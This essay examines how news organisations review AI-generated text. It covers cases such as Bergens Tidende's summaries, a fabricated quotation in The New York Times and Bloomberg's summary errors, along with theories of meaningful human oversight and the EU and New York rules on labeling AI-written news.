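In September 2023, Norway's largest newspaper, VG, published an unchecked AI summary saying that the footballer Erling Haaland had been shot. In fact a photographer had taken pictures of him posing as a Viking, and the mistake came from a single word that the model misinterpreted. Newsrooms responded by having a person read the summaries before publication.

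The best case for this kind of review comes from *Bergens Tidende*, a regional daily with the same owner as VG. Its reporters publish 15 to 20 stories of their own a day. The paper does not currently allow AI to write them, but AI produces a short version of each finished story, which the reporter and then an editor check. In *I have a front-row seat to Norway’s cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment* (Trattner, 2026), the paper's development editor, Jan Stian Vold, estimated that checking takes the reporter between a few seconds and a couple of minutes, and the editor another minute or two. Writing the short version by hand takes a reporter three to five minutes.

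At their fastest, the two checks together take little more than a minute, which saves at least two minutes per story. At their slowest, they take four minutes, which is as long as an average reporter takes to write the story and a minute longer than a quick one takes. For 20 stories a day, the result could range from a loss of 20 minutes to a saving of 80. The AI compares better if an editor would have read a reporter's own version anyway, because the editor's time then cancels out and even the reporter's slowest check, at two minutes, is quicker than the fastest writing.

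Vold guesses that about one in ten short versions needs a fix, usually because the grammar is clumsy or the summary misses what the reporter considers the main point. He says hallucinations almost never occur, and the newspaper knows of no critical mistake it has published this way.

All of these figures are one editor's estimates, and nobody has timed the work. Such estimates may be unreliable. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that many clinicians felt less burdened when they edited AI-drafted replies to patients, but the measured time savings were inconsistent. Vold's figure of one in ten includes only the flaws that people at the newspaper noticed. Trattner, a professor at the University of Bergen, is not a disinterested observer, because *Bergens Tidende* and its owner, Schibsted Media, are partners in the research centre he directs and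 help fund it, as he discloses.

Even with these reservations, review plausibly works well here, because the reporter knows what happened, who said what and which qualification matters, and can judge the summary without researching the subject first. Trattner contrasts this with office work, where the person who receives a poor AI-generated document often has to work out first what a good one would contain. In a survey of 1,150 American employees, respondents reported spending nearly two hours dealing with each such document. This figure is self-reported and concerns much longer texts, so it isn't an estimate of how long someone unfamiliar with the story would need to check a news summary.

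The ease of the task may matter as much as the reporter's knowledge. Johanna Johansson, who works on AI at Schibsted, told Trattner that hallucinations are "surprisingly common" in AI-generated content generally, but summarising one finished article may produce fewer of them. Trattner acknowledges that he cannot separate the two explanations. A newsroom could separate them by giving the same summaries to the reporter and to an editor who had not read the story, and comparing what each caught.

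*For the record*, a review of research on voice technology in healthcare, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. This was an improvement, but a substantial number of serious errors remained. In simulations with newer systems that draft a note from a consultation, clinicians spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing each draft.

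The *Bergens Tidende* result should not be generalized to every newsroom where people review AI-generated text. At McClatchy, for instance, editors can approve a new version of a story without involving the reporter. Even a story's author may overlook a gap that would mislead readers who have only the summary, because the author knows the whole story and can easily fill in what is missing.

### The arithmetic of errors and time

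The number of errors that reach readers depends on three things:

published errors = items × share with an error × (1 − catch rate).

To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a newsroom generates 200 items a day, 20 of which contain one error each. Reviewers who catch 90% of the errors would let through two a day, or 60 over a 30-day month, while reviewers who catch 60% would let through eight a day, or 240 over the month.

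Now suppose a better model reduces the share of flawed items to 2%, so there are four errors a day. If the reviewers grow so used to clean copy that they catch only 40% of errors, 2.4 a day get through, slightly more than when the model made five times as many errors and the reviewers were alert. There is no evidence that catch rates fall this far in newsrooms, but a publisher who measures only the model's quality would not notice if they did.

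Adding a second reviewer may help less than a simple calculation suggests. If two people each catch 80% of errors and their misses are independent, only 4% of errors get past both. But both may believe the same smooth sentence, and each may read less carefully because the other is also reading.

Time limits how many items people can review. Reading 10,000 versions at one minute each takes about 167 hours, or nearly 21 eight-hour days for one person. A minute is enough to read 150 words but hardly enough to compare them with a long article. At four minutes each, the slow end of the *Bergens Tidende* estimates, the 10,000 versions would take 667 hours.

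NRK ran into this limit during the 2025 election campaign, when it wanted to use AI to look for misleading claims and foreign influence in a large collection of TikTok videos. In *The GenAI Catch-22*, its AI manager said that staff could not go through 10,000 AI-generated fact-checks by hand, just as they could not go through the 10,000 videos. NRK settled for a simpler analysis of which parliamentary candidates got the most engagement.

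Simon, in *Neither humans-in-the-loop nor transparency labels will save the news media*, sees a basic conflict between requiring a person to check every item and using AI to produce text at scale, which is why publishers want it. He also expects tired or hurried journalists to start approving whatever the system gives them. Beck and colleagues cite experiments that support him about hurried journalists, in which people stuck more closely to an AI's suggestion when they had less time to decide. A newsroom that gives its reviewers 30 seconds per item instead of a minute can publish twice as much, but it should expect them to catch a smaller share of the errors.

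Simon's argument is weaker for tasks that journalists used to do by hand. If writing a summary takes four minutes and checking one takes two, review halves the time saved. The argument is strongest for text that would not exist without AI. Nobody would have written 10,000 versions by hand, so there is no writing time to save, and every minute of review is extra work. Simon accepts that oversight can be more or less frequent, but thinks that the tension remains. He cites a six-country survey by the Reuters Institute in which only a third of respondents thought that journalists always or often check what generative AI produces.

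### Two errors that reached readers

On 14 April 2026 *The New York Times* quoted Pierre Poilievre, the leader of Canada's Conservative Party, as calling politicians who had changed sides "turncoats". He had not said this; an AI tool had summarised his views and presented the summary as a quotation. The quotation also appeared in print, on page A7, and the paper did not correct it until 1 May, according to Pixel Envy's *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre*. A reader appears to have been the first to object, replying to the reporter's Bluesky post the day after publication, according to Unpublished's *The New York Times Got Caught Using AI Hallucinations in Its Reporting*.

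In their note, which Willison (2026) reproduces, the editors blame the reporter for not checking what the tool returned. She was the paper's Canada bureau chief, so neither inexperience nor ignorance of the subject explains the lapse. It is less clear what the editors did, but any editing the article received before it went to print did not remove the quotation. According to Pugliese's *NYT just sent a memo to all freelancers on use of A.I*, the *Times* had still given no public update on the incident when it reminded its freelancers of its AI policy.

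An editor would have had little reason to suspect the error, since an opposition leader might well call defectors turncoats. To catch it, someone had to ask for the speech and look for the words. Judging by the note, the AI had supplied material for a reporter's own article, so a rule that a person must approve AI-written articles would not have covered this case.

Bloomberg's errors were much easier to find. In early 2025 the financial news company began placing AI-generated bullet points at the top of most of its stories. By the end of March it had corrected at least three dozen of them that year, according to a *New York Times* report cited in *Bloomberg has a rocky start with AI summaries* (Roush, 2025). One article correctly reported that President Trump would announce car tariffs as soon as that day, but its summary gave the wrong timing for a broader set of tariffs. Another summary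 wrongly stated that the United Steelworkers union opposed a mill owner's plans (The Washington Times, 2025). Anyone could have caught both mistakes by comparing the summaries with the articles.

Probably no one had to make the comparison. Bloomberg said that its journalists had "full control" over whether a summary appeared, before and after publication, and could remove any that fell short of its standards. *Bloomberg and the Bots* (Darcy, 2025) reports that staff said they could not stop the system from publishing errors. Even the company's account resembles a human on the loop more than a human in the loop. The corrections are therefore weak evidence of how well journalists catch errors when they do read the text.

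Bloomberg also said that it published thousands of articles a day and that 99% of its AI summaries met its standards, according to the blog kimjc00, which relays the *Times* report. Even if the company produced only 1,000 summaries a day, the remaining 1% would come to about 900 in three months, far more than the three dozen or so known corrections. Journalists may have removed many of the substandard summaries before publication, and some may have had faults too small to need a correction. Others may have stayed online because nobody noticed their faults.

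## Editing a finished draft and controlling how it is made

Post-hoc review means checking and correcting a text after an AI system has produced it and before publication. Even an editor who catches every error this way has not chosen the draft's opening, its emphasis or the documents it is based on. Control includes the ability to correct a text, but also the ability to shape or stop its production by deciding on the task, the sources, the instructions, the volume and whether to use the tool at all.

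Editing a finished draft and controlling how it is made differ in how much work a change takes and how long it lasts, although a reviewer with unlimited time and the right to rewrite could produce exactly the same articles as an editor with control. If a tool keeps leaving defendants' pleas out of court summaries, a reviewer has to notice and fix the omission every time. An editor with control can change the instruction once, or stop using the tool for court stories. The new instruction may only partly work, as Yu and colleagues found when they told models to preserve the meaning of articles.

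*Look Before You Prompt, and After* (2026) describes how 17 people who had used language models to write software tutorials controlled the process. Before asking for a draft, they gathered material, sometimes restricted the model to part of it, and specified the length, audience or tone. One described "a lot of front-end work". Afterwards they combined pieces of several outputs into the final tutorial.

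These writers made the early decisions themselves, but in a newsroom someone else may make them. In the BBC's pilot of AI summaries, for example, journalists use a single approved prompt, so whoever approved it controls the instructions. A news organisation can therefore have considerable control over its AI text while the editor on duty only reviews it.

### Tracking and tracing

Much of the philosophical work on this kind of control comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where campaigners and governments have called for "meaningful human control" over the use of lethal force. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) try to define the phrase and argue that having a person in the loop is not enough for such control. The person may influence one part of a process but not the part that matters morally, or may know so little that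 the job amounts to pushing a button when a light comes on. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* adds that a human presence does least to guarantee control when a system works at a speed and scale far beyond what people can follow.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start from a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On that theory, people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the process to include machines and arrive at two conditions, which they call tracking and tracing.

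Tracking requires a system to respond to the relevant human reasons and facts, so that it would have behaved differently if they had been different. Good results alone do not establish this. The researchers describe an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies perfectly until someone discovered that it was detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf photographs. It would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

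A summarising tool could go wrong in the same way. Suppose it relies almost entirely on the first six paragraphs of an article. Reporters put the most important facts first, so its summaries are usually good, but it selects facts by their position rather than their importance. It fails when a court story has a crucial legal qualification in the ninth paragraph. A newsroom can test for this by moving the qualification, or by changing "charged" to "convicted", and checking whether the summary changes as it should.

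The condition applies to the whole arrangement, including the people who operate it, so a tool and an editor together may satisfy it even if the tool alone does not. An editor with ten minutes and the original article could notice that the qualification is missing and restore it. If the editor had only the summary, they would approve the same text whether or not the original contained a qualification, and the arrangement would fail to track the facts.

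Tracing requires at least one person, somewhere between design and use, who understands both the system's capabilities and possible effects and that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. In the researchers' military example, this requirement is not met because programmers know the weapon's limits but think its use is the commanders' business, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The same could happen in a newsroom if developers know that the summarising tool drops qualifications but assume that editors will restore them, while the editor with ten minutes to review the draft assumes that the tool is reliable.

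Neither condition requires the person in control to be present when the text appears. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that separate traffic lanes could keep a self-driving car under control even if it can't handle cyclists. Similarly, a newsroom could gain more control by deciding to use a tool only for weather reports than by having an editor skim every court summary.

The account leaves open whose reasons the system should respond to, which is a serious gap in a newsroom where the publisher wants volume and the reporter wants accuracy. Control in this sense also doesn't guarantee quality. A commander who knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack controls the weapon, and the owners of a propaganda site control an AI tool that produces exactly the falsehoods they want.

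### An editor with ten minutes

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, ask the narrower question of when a person who supervises a system is effective at reducing risk. They argue that the person must have causal power, epistemic access (sufficient knowledge of the situation), self-control and fitting intentions, and that these four conditions are together sufficient. Effectiveness comes in degrees, and how much is enough depends on what is at stake.

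An editor might receive a 600-word AI draft about hospital waiting times, based on a health authority's report, ten minutes before it is due on the website.

Causal power means being able to make a relevant difference. The editor seems to have it, since they can correct, hold or reject the draft. But Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work or a workplace that ignores the supervisor's decisions by default. Rejection would be a pseudo-option if the website published the draft at the deadline anyway. The editor also has only ten minutes, which is enough to repair sentences but not to have the story reported again. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants who oversaw a drone without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to its crash, than those who had one.

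The ten-minute limit reduces epistemic access most. If the draft contains 15 claims and each takes two minutes to check against the health authority's report, the editor can check only five. A health specialist will choose those five better than a sports editor would. Sterz and colleagues also discuss having people form their own view of a case before they see the system's output, so that the output doesn't anchor their judgment. This editor would have to read the report first, which would use up the ten minutes before they opened the draft.

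An editor has self-control if they can choose and carry out any available course of action. A rested editor with one draft presumably has this control, but the same person may be unable to concentrate on the fortieth draft of a shift, even with ten minutes for each.

Having fitting intentions mostly means wanting to do the job properly, but other duties can interfere. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a manager who must both choose the best candidates and watch for unfairness in the software that ranks them. An editor who must fill a slot on the website while looking for reasons to reject the draft has a similar conflict. Having to explain their decisions may make people take more care, but if only a rejection requires a written report, they may hesitate to reject.

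Giving the editor twenty minutes instead of ten would improve their knowledge, but it would not make their rejections take effect. Some of the remaining problems concern the job itself. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) builds on the four conditions and argues that motivating, satisfying work makes fitting intentions more likely. Few people would describe approving summaries all day as motivating or satisfying.

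The two accounts offer definitions and arguments for them, but no data on newsrooms. They are useful mainly for distinguishing failures that the phrase "a human reviewed it" lumps together.

### How judgment can pass to the model

*FAccT-Checked*, a review by Sorrentino, Barbini and Gatica-Perez, applies similar concerns to journalism. It divides editorial authority into decision rights (who chooses what gets published), epistemic warrant (whose claims to knowledge count as legitimate) and responsibility (who can be held accountable). The ten-minute editor formally keeps decision rights and responsibility, but epistemic warrant can shift to the model if the editor accepts the draft's account of what matters in the hospital report because the draft reads like a good news story.

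The three researchers describe how this can happen without anyone deciding it should. Automation bias is one cause. People also respond socially to software that writes politely and fluently, and begin to treat it as something like a colleague.

A model can imitate a newspaper's vocabulary, structure and tone. Copy in the newspaper's style has usually been through its editing process, so an editor may reasonably infer from the style that somebody has applied the paper's standards. This inference, which the researchers call normative projection, fails when the style comes from a prompt or training data.

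When the tool writes the first draft, the journalist responds to its framing, and rejecting or thoroughly revising that draft can take more mental effort than writing from scratch. A model's plausible explanations can also falsely reassure the editor. *FAccT-Checked* argues that these mechanisms together turn the journalist from an author into a validator. It argues that letting journalists approve or edit the output does not reverse this change, because approving and editing are what a validator does.

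Thäsler-Kordonouri and Koliska reach a similar conclusion in *Journalistic Agency and Power in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) by constructing scenarios. With no AI, journalists make every decision. In a hybrid newsroom, they delegate some tasks, monitor the tool and keep the final say. Where AI does nearly everything, the journalist becomes a "supervising bystander". In every scenario, people outside the newsroom direct their complaints to a person or a news organisation, even as the power to decide moves to the technology.

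Nobody knows how often any of this happens. *FAccT-Checked* is a narrative review in which the researchers selected and interpreted 209 publications and other records. They did not measure how often editors defer to models, and they call for empirical studies. They also acknowledge that another team might have organised the literature differently. Some of the work they cite describes journalists who followed an algorithm's preferences despite knowing it was unreliable. But the researchers also treat the growing number of newsrooms that use AI for writing, analysis and personalisation as a sign that the transfer of judgment is now typical. That goes too far, because editors can use AI every day and still overrule it whenever they disagree.

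### What a first draft does to the final text

To find out whether drafts influence the people who edit them, researchers need to see what the person supplied, what the model returned and what the person kept. *Developing Story* (2024) was an early attempt to do this for journalism. It looked for signs of journalists at work in WildChat, a public collection of about 650,000 conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It found people generating articles for two news outlets, one in southern California and one in a small Mediterranean country. In one conversation, the user gave the model an interview transcript and an earlier article from the same outlet, and developed the new article over several exchanges.

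These journalists exercised control by choosing the material and repeatedly adjusting their requests. The logs are a valuable record of what journalists were already doing with early chatbots. But they cover only two outlets, found by hand, so they can't show how common the practice was. They also include no version that the same journalist wrote unaided, so nobody can tell how much the model's draft changed the story.

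A newer experiment includes that comparison, but for opinions instead of news. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 British adults to rate their agreement with political proposals, list their reasons for each as bullet points and write a paragraph of at least 100 words on each. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then produced a paragraph from one of these three inputs, and participants had to edit it until it reflected their opinion.

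Participants changed only 23% of the AI paragraphs, mostly very slightly. Readers who did not know which paragraphs involved AI judged the same participants to be more extreme (by 4.5 points on a 100-point scale), more confident (by 7.8) and less angry (by 3.7) when they used AI. Editing and approving the draft did not remove the difference, even though participants had just written down what they thought and could compare the draft with their own words.

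Participants preferred the AI version in 63% of cases, and in about half of those they said it expressed their opinion better than their own paragraph did. So some of them edited lightly because they were satisfied, not because they were inattentive. But the AI also made participants seem more extreme, which on the whole they did not want.

The experiment also allows a rough comparison between changing what the model is given and improving the review afterwards. When the model received only the numerical rating, readers' impressions of the writer shifted by an average of 10.5 points across 20 scales. The shift was almost the same with bullet points (10.2), but fell to 4.8 when the model had the person's full paragraph to rewrite. A follow-up with 669 new participants tested warnings, such as that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme. The warnings had no reliable effect on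 how often people edited the text.

If this carries over to news, a draft based on a reporter's finished article should stay closer to the reporter's judgment than one based on notes. Other early interventions were less successful. Adding an instruction to preserve the writer's position did not significantly reduce the exaggeration. Generating several paragraphs and selecting among them reduced unwanted distortions, but users liked the results less.

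In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) examined how such influence comes about. Participants wrote about whether social media is good for society, using an assistant that was set to favour one side and suggested text whenever they paused for about two seconds. The researchers analysed 1,291 writing sessions and interviewed 19 people while playing back a recording of their writing. Writers often started judging suggestions before they had worked out their own ideas, and then developed what the assistant had proposed. Topics the assistant raised were more likely to appear in the final text, even after the researchers accounted for wording that people had accepted directly.

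The writers did not notice this influence. They felt fully in control because they could always edit the text, and publishers give the same reason for trusting review. But the assistant, which ran on a model from the GPT-3 family, was biased on purpose and offered short suggestions while people were writing. Editors usually get a complete draft from a tool that nobody has deliberately slanted, so the effect on them could be weaker or stronger.

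People sometimes rework AI drafts. *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026) studied beginners who wrote audio descriptions, the narration that tells blind viewers what is happening on screen. The better of two kinds of AI draft cut their working time by more than half. They made substantial changes to content, timing and structure, but could miss subtle inaccuracies or stick to the draft's wording. The journalism students who made videos with an AI tool also rewrote much of each script.

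One reason for the difference may be how finished a draft looks. *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) cites research in which people found AI-assisted scientific prose more readable, which can make writers more confident and lead them to edit less. A poor choice of angle in a smooth news story is harder to notice than clumsy writing in a script, but none of these experiments tested professional editors on such a story.

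### Two newsrooms, one text

Suppose two newsrooms publish the same article about a council's decision to close a swimming pool, and every statement in it is true. In the first newsroom, a tool drafts stories from council documents, and the editor can only correct, approve or reject them. In the second, the editor could have added other sources, changed the tool's instructions or sent a reporter instead, but considered the council's documents sufficient and let the tool write the draft.

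Readers of the two sites get the same article, but the first newsroom got the story right only because the council's documents happened to be enough. If a local swimming club had published an engineer's report that put the cost of repairs at half the council's estimate, the first newsroom's tool would have produced the same draft, because it uses only council documents, and the editor would probably have approved it. The second editor had to decide which sources to use, and so had a reason to ask whether anyone disputed the estimate.

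This is again the tracking condition, which concerns what each newsroom would have published if the facts had been different. The article itself contains no evidence of that.

The second editor might, however, accept the default sources every day and never hear about the engineer's report. Both newsrooms would then publish the same one-sided story, and the second editor's extra powers would make no difference. Control helps only if somebody uses it when it matters, which depends on the knowledge, attention and motives in Sterz and colleagues' list. Using it also takes time, so an editor who chooses the sources for every story about a swimming pool may save little by having a machine write the rest.

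### Is the power to reject enough?

An editor who can refuse any text arguably has all the control that matters, since nothing is published without their consent. Newspaper editors have always published articles they did not write. Sterz and colleagues offer some support for this view. They say that when software recommends which applicants a university should admit, it might be enough if the person in charge can disregard a recommendation and report problems to the provider.

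The argument works when editors can easily reject the AI's text. At *Bergens Tidende*, a reporter who dislikes the AI's short version can quickly write another. A Bloomberg article can run without bullet points. Editors can then insist on a high standard because very little depends on the generated text.

Rejection costs more when the AI draft is the story. If the editor asks the tool to try again and the quality of each attempt is independent of the last, then

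average review time per published article = minutes per draft ÷ share of drafts that are acceptable.

If an editor spends ten minutes reviewing each draft and can accept half of them, each published article takes 20 minutes of review. If the editor can accept only a fifth, each takes 50 minutes, and writing the article by hand may be quicker. If every draft has the same fault because the tool uses only council documents, none is acceptable, and rejecting more drafts will not produce the story about the engineer's report.

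A traditional editor could avoid this problem by telling the reporter to call the swimming club. That instruction does more than a veto because it changes how the reporter produces the next version. A veto also doesn't help if the editor doesn't notice an omission.

The power to reject a text gives an editor real control over whether it appears. That is enough for a summary that the editor can compare with the original and easily do without. It gives the editor much less influence over what an article is about when the newsroom needs the article and nobody has reported it independently. Sterz and colleagues point out that an unattractive option is still a genuine one, but an editor with ten minutes and an empty slot will seldom reject the article.

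### "Controlled change" in Dutch newsrooms

In *On Controlled Change*, Dodds, Yeung and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 people at Dutch news organisations, including the broadcaster NOS, the news agency ANP and the newspapers *NRC* and *De Volkskrant*. They concluded, in contrast to some other research, that journalists were setting the terms on which AI entered their work and did not see their professional authority as inherently under threat. The title comes from an editor-in-chief who expected "a controlled change" in which AI would support journalism without replacing it.

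The interviewees described three ways of keeping control. They wrote guidelines that they expected to revise as the technology developed. They tried out tools before adopting them, and in one newsroom colleagues met in the evening to write prompts together. They also discussed what they should not delegate. A technology journalist objected to having a model summarise a 30-page report, because he was paid to read it critically.

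These activities go well beyond correcting finished drafts. Guidelines can rule out a task before any text exists, and people who write their own prompts help shape the instructions. This counts against the claim that AI inevitably reduces journalists to approving its output.

The evidence is limited, though. The interviews took place between May and August 2023, within a year of ChatGPT's release, and lasted 34 minutes on average. Several interviewees were editors-in-chief, strategy directors or innovation managers, who are more likely than most to have a say in the rules. Dodds and colleagues did not observe anyone at work or compare AI drafts with published articles. The details are also less reassuring than the conclusion. The newsroom with the prompt-writing sessions had sent its IT department a list of things it wanted AI to do and hoped that someone there would start testing. It is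 also unclear whether journalists in less senior roles could refuse a tool.

One Dutch journalist asked ChatGPT what to write about a year of war in Ukraine and received ten suggestions, not all of them useful. The journalist could discard any of them and presumably felt in charge, as did the writers in Bhat and colleagues' sessions, whose texts nevertheless followed the assistant's topics. Interviews can't distinguish a journalist who is in control from one who merely feels that way. This is as much a problem for *FAccT-Checked* as for the Dutch study. People who hand over judgment without noticing would not mention it in interviews, so its absence from their accounts is not evidence that it didn't happen.

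A newsroom could test whether an AI draft influences the editors who revise it by giving ten editors the same documents. Half would write a story from scratch while the other half edited an AI draft, and the groups would swap tasks for a second story. If the edited versions shared an angle that few editors chose when writing from scratch, the draft had influenced their choice, however much control they reported.

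## When the law counts human review as real

Since 2 August 2026, publishers in the European Union have had a legal reason to show that somebody reviewed their AI text. Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act requires organisations to label AI-generated or AI-altered text that they publish to inform people about matters of public interest. They can leave out the label if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for it, which means answering for the publication legally or professionally.

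The article does not require a newspaper to review anything. A publisher can have an editor review a text, or skip the review and tell readers that AI produced the text. Whether the publisher is liable for a false statement in it is a separate legal question.

### Which texts need a label

The best guide to these rules is the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), dated 20 July. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, so a court may be stricter or more lenient than the guidelines.

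The Commission interprets "public interest" broadly to include politics, the courts, public health, the environment, consumer safety and any economic, scientific or cultural development that people might debate. One of its examples is an AI-generated summary of a reporter's article about a town council decision, so generated versions can need a label even if a person wrote the original. A news summary that a chatbot produces only for the user who asked for it does not count as published text. This rule therefore probably doesn't cover many answers from tools like *TIME*'s AI Agent, although another part of Article 50 requires chatbots to make clear that they are AI.

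The duty falls on the organisation that decides to use the AI system, not on the journalists it employs. Publishers outside the EU have the same duty if they expect people in the EU to read the text. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies. A media group with a turnover of €1 billion could face a fine of up to €30 million, and a local paper with a turnover of €2 million could face one of up to €60,000.

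### What counts as review

Human review and editorial control are alternatives. The European Commission describes human review as a deliberate examination of a text's substance by someone with relevant knowledge and professional judgment, which must at least include checking the facts. Editorial control belongs to a responsible editor or editorial body that can approve, change or reject the substance on substantive grounds, such as accuracy and the trustworthiness of the sources. The editor or editorial body must exercise this control in practice.

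Spell-checking, grammar corrections and other purely formal checks do not count as human review, and neither does automated review or the mere existence of an editorial policy. The Commission also excludes "cursory editorial approval without substantive engagement". In one of its examples, AI-generated articles still need a label after a second AI system reviews and edits them and a human editor gives them a superficial grammar check.

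The exemption no longer applies if an AI system makes a substantive change to a text after an editor has signed off on it.

The requirement for editorial responsibility is easier to meet. Someone must hold ultimate legal responsibility for the publication, but this can be the publishing company or an editorial board instead of an individual. The Commission says the public should be able to find the identity and contact details of the responsible person, company or function easily, for instance in a website's legal information. A publisher can therefore meet the requirement without telling readers who checked a particular article.

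These tests rule out the most superficial forms of human review, but they require much less than control over how a text is produced. In the earlier example of the council's swimming pool, the editor who could only correct, approve or reject drafts could satisfy the guidelines by checking the draft's facts, without knowing about the engineer's report. The guidelines' mention of trustworthy sources gives an editor some reason to look beyond the draft, but it concerns the sources a text uses more than those it omits.

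The exemption also has a potentially large loophole. The Commission says news organisations may rely on their existing editorial processes and standards to qualify. That is reasonable for a paper that already checks its copy carefully, but after years of staff cuts, the existing process at many newsrooms may be one hurried read. The guidelines don't explain what happens if a publisher's normal process falls short of the tests for human review.

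### A press release, a summary and five versions

Suppose a hospital issues a press release saying that its new clinic has halved waiting times. An AI tool turns it into a news item, and an editor compares the two line by line. The comparison would show whether the tool had changed anything, but not whether waiting times had halved. To check the claim, the editor would have to get the figures from the hospital or, better, from the health authority.

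The editor could instead attribute the claim to the hospital. That leaves less to verify, but a careful editor would still ask whether the hospital is a reliable source on its own performance. A newspaper might also argue that it has always published press releases this way and that comparing the texts is its normal process. It is unclear whether that argument would succeed, because none of the Commission's examples of reviewed text involves a press release. A newsroom that only compares the texts would be safer adding a label.

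A 60-word summary that an editor approves in ten seconds is an easier case. At a typical reading speed of about 240 words a minute, the editor could read only 40 words of the summary in that time, and none of the original article. This looks like cursory approval, so the summary would need a label.

The guidelines set no minimum time for review. A *Bergens Tidende* reporter checking the short version of their own story may need only a few seconds, so a regulator would need to know who gave a ten-second approval before judging whether the review was real.

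An editor's approval of a story, however thorough the check, does not carry over to personalised versions that an AI tool writes afterwards. The European Commission treats text that AI reformulates after sign-off as AI-generated, and a rewrite that drops a safety requirement, as one did in Yu and colleagues' test, would almost certainly count as a substantive change. Each version therefore needs its own review or a label. A newsroom that makes five versions of each of 20 stories a day produces 100 texts, and reviewing them for two minutes each would take three hours and 20 minutes.

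Approving the prompt in advance would not solve this, because the exemption depends on someone examining the resulting text. Checking a sample would not cover the rest. A newsroom with thousands of versions will probably label them, which is easy and honest with readers. If the tool generates a version only when a reader asks for it, the newsroom may not need this label, because the text may not count as published. The guidelines are less clear about versions that a site automatically generates for one reader.

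### New York's FAIR News Act

By contrast, the New York Fundamental Artificial Intelligence Requirements in News Act, or FAIR News Act, as introduced in February 2026, would have required both human review and labels for AI-generated news. The version the legislature passed in June kept the labeling requirement, but it is unclear whether it kept the review requirement. The Senate approved the bill 53 to 7 and the Assembly 130 to 1, according to The Post-Journal's *FAIR News Act heads to Hochul for signature* (2026).

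The version that passed requires news organisations operating in the state to put clear disclaimers on content that generative AI has wholly or substantially created. Manfredi (2026) reports in *New York Passes Legislation Requiring AI Disclosures in News Content* that the legislation also contains safeguards for journalists' sources. Web publishers that fail to disclose could face fines of up to $5,000, according to Straight Arrow's *New York wants cigarette-style labels on AI-generated fake news*.

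New York's labeling exemption covers content eligible for copyright registration. American copyright protects only human authorship, so the exemption depends on how much a person contributed to the text, not on how carefully anyone checked it. Suppose an editor spends an hour verifying an AI draft and finds nothing to change. The publisher could omit the label in the EU but probably not in New York, because the editor has written nothing. An editor who rewrote most of the draft might avoid the label in both places. Articles that mix human and AI writing would be harder to classify, since copyright can protect only the human-written parts.

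Publishers object that the bill violates the constitutional protection of free speech. Diane Kennedy, president of the New York News Publishers Association, told Straight Arrow that it would let the government dictate what a newspaper publishes. This objection has some precedent in *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), in which the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that required newspapers to print replies from political candidates they had criticised. Requiring a short factual notice about how a text was produced is less intrusive than requiring a candidate's reply, but the state would still be making newspapers print it.

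Kennedy also argues that the label would imply that an accurate AI-generated story lacked credibility. Lobbyists for publishers and television companies add that the law might do little to stop AI-generated misinformation. Two days after Senator Patricia Fahy introduced the bill, a content farm called National Today reported that it had already become law. The site publishes such stories under the names of authors who probably don't exist, so it seems unlikely to label them honestly.

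The unions and other supporters reply that readers should be able to tell AI-generated content from on-the-ground reporting, and that media companies should be open about using AI to produce stories. Lobbying records show that journalists' unions led the push for the bill. They want to stop publishers from using chatbots to do writers' work, and a label that readers dislike would give publishers less reason to do so. Publishers have their own interest in cheaper copy, and neither side's argument is wrong just because it has something to gain.

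Whether a verified story should carry a label depends on what the label is for. If it warns readers that nobody has checked the text, Kennedy is right that a verified story should not carry one, and the European exemption meets her objection. If it tells readers who or what wrote the text, as the unions want, human review is no reason to remove it.

It is unclear whether Governor Kathy Hochul has signed or vetoed the FAIR News Act. In November 2026 she vetoed a separate bill that would have required generative AI platforms to warn users that their output might be inaccurate (Campbell, 2026, *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*). She said the bill applied the same rule to every system regardless of context, including systems producing artistic work that isn't meant to be factual, and that it might be unconstitutional. The first objection fits the FAIR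 News Act poorly because the act is limited to news, but the constitutional objection could be stronger because the act regulates the press directly.

### What readers can tell

Readers in the EU cannot conclude much when an article has no AI label. A person may have written it, the publisher may have used the exemption for AI-written text that an editor has checked, or the publisher may be breaking the law.

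The Reuters Institute's six-country survey suggests that many readers doubt that editors review AI text. The survey measures beliefs rather than newsroom practice, and few respondents can have seen such a review. They may underestimate how much review happens at *Bergens Tidende* and overestimate it at other publishers.

Labels may also reduce trust. In a Gallup survey that Straight Arrow cites, more than a third of respondents said they would trust information less if a news outlet disclosed that AI had helped write it, while 7% said they would trust it more. Respondents were predicting their own reactions, and in practice they might not notice a label on a weather report, or might care more about the newspaper's name. But publishers who believe these predictions have an incentive to avoid labels, and in the EU they can do so by claiming that an editor reviewed the text.

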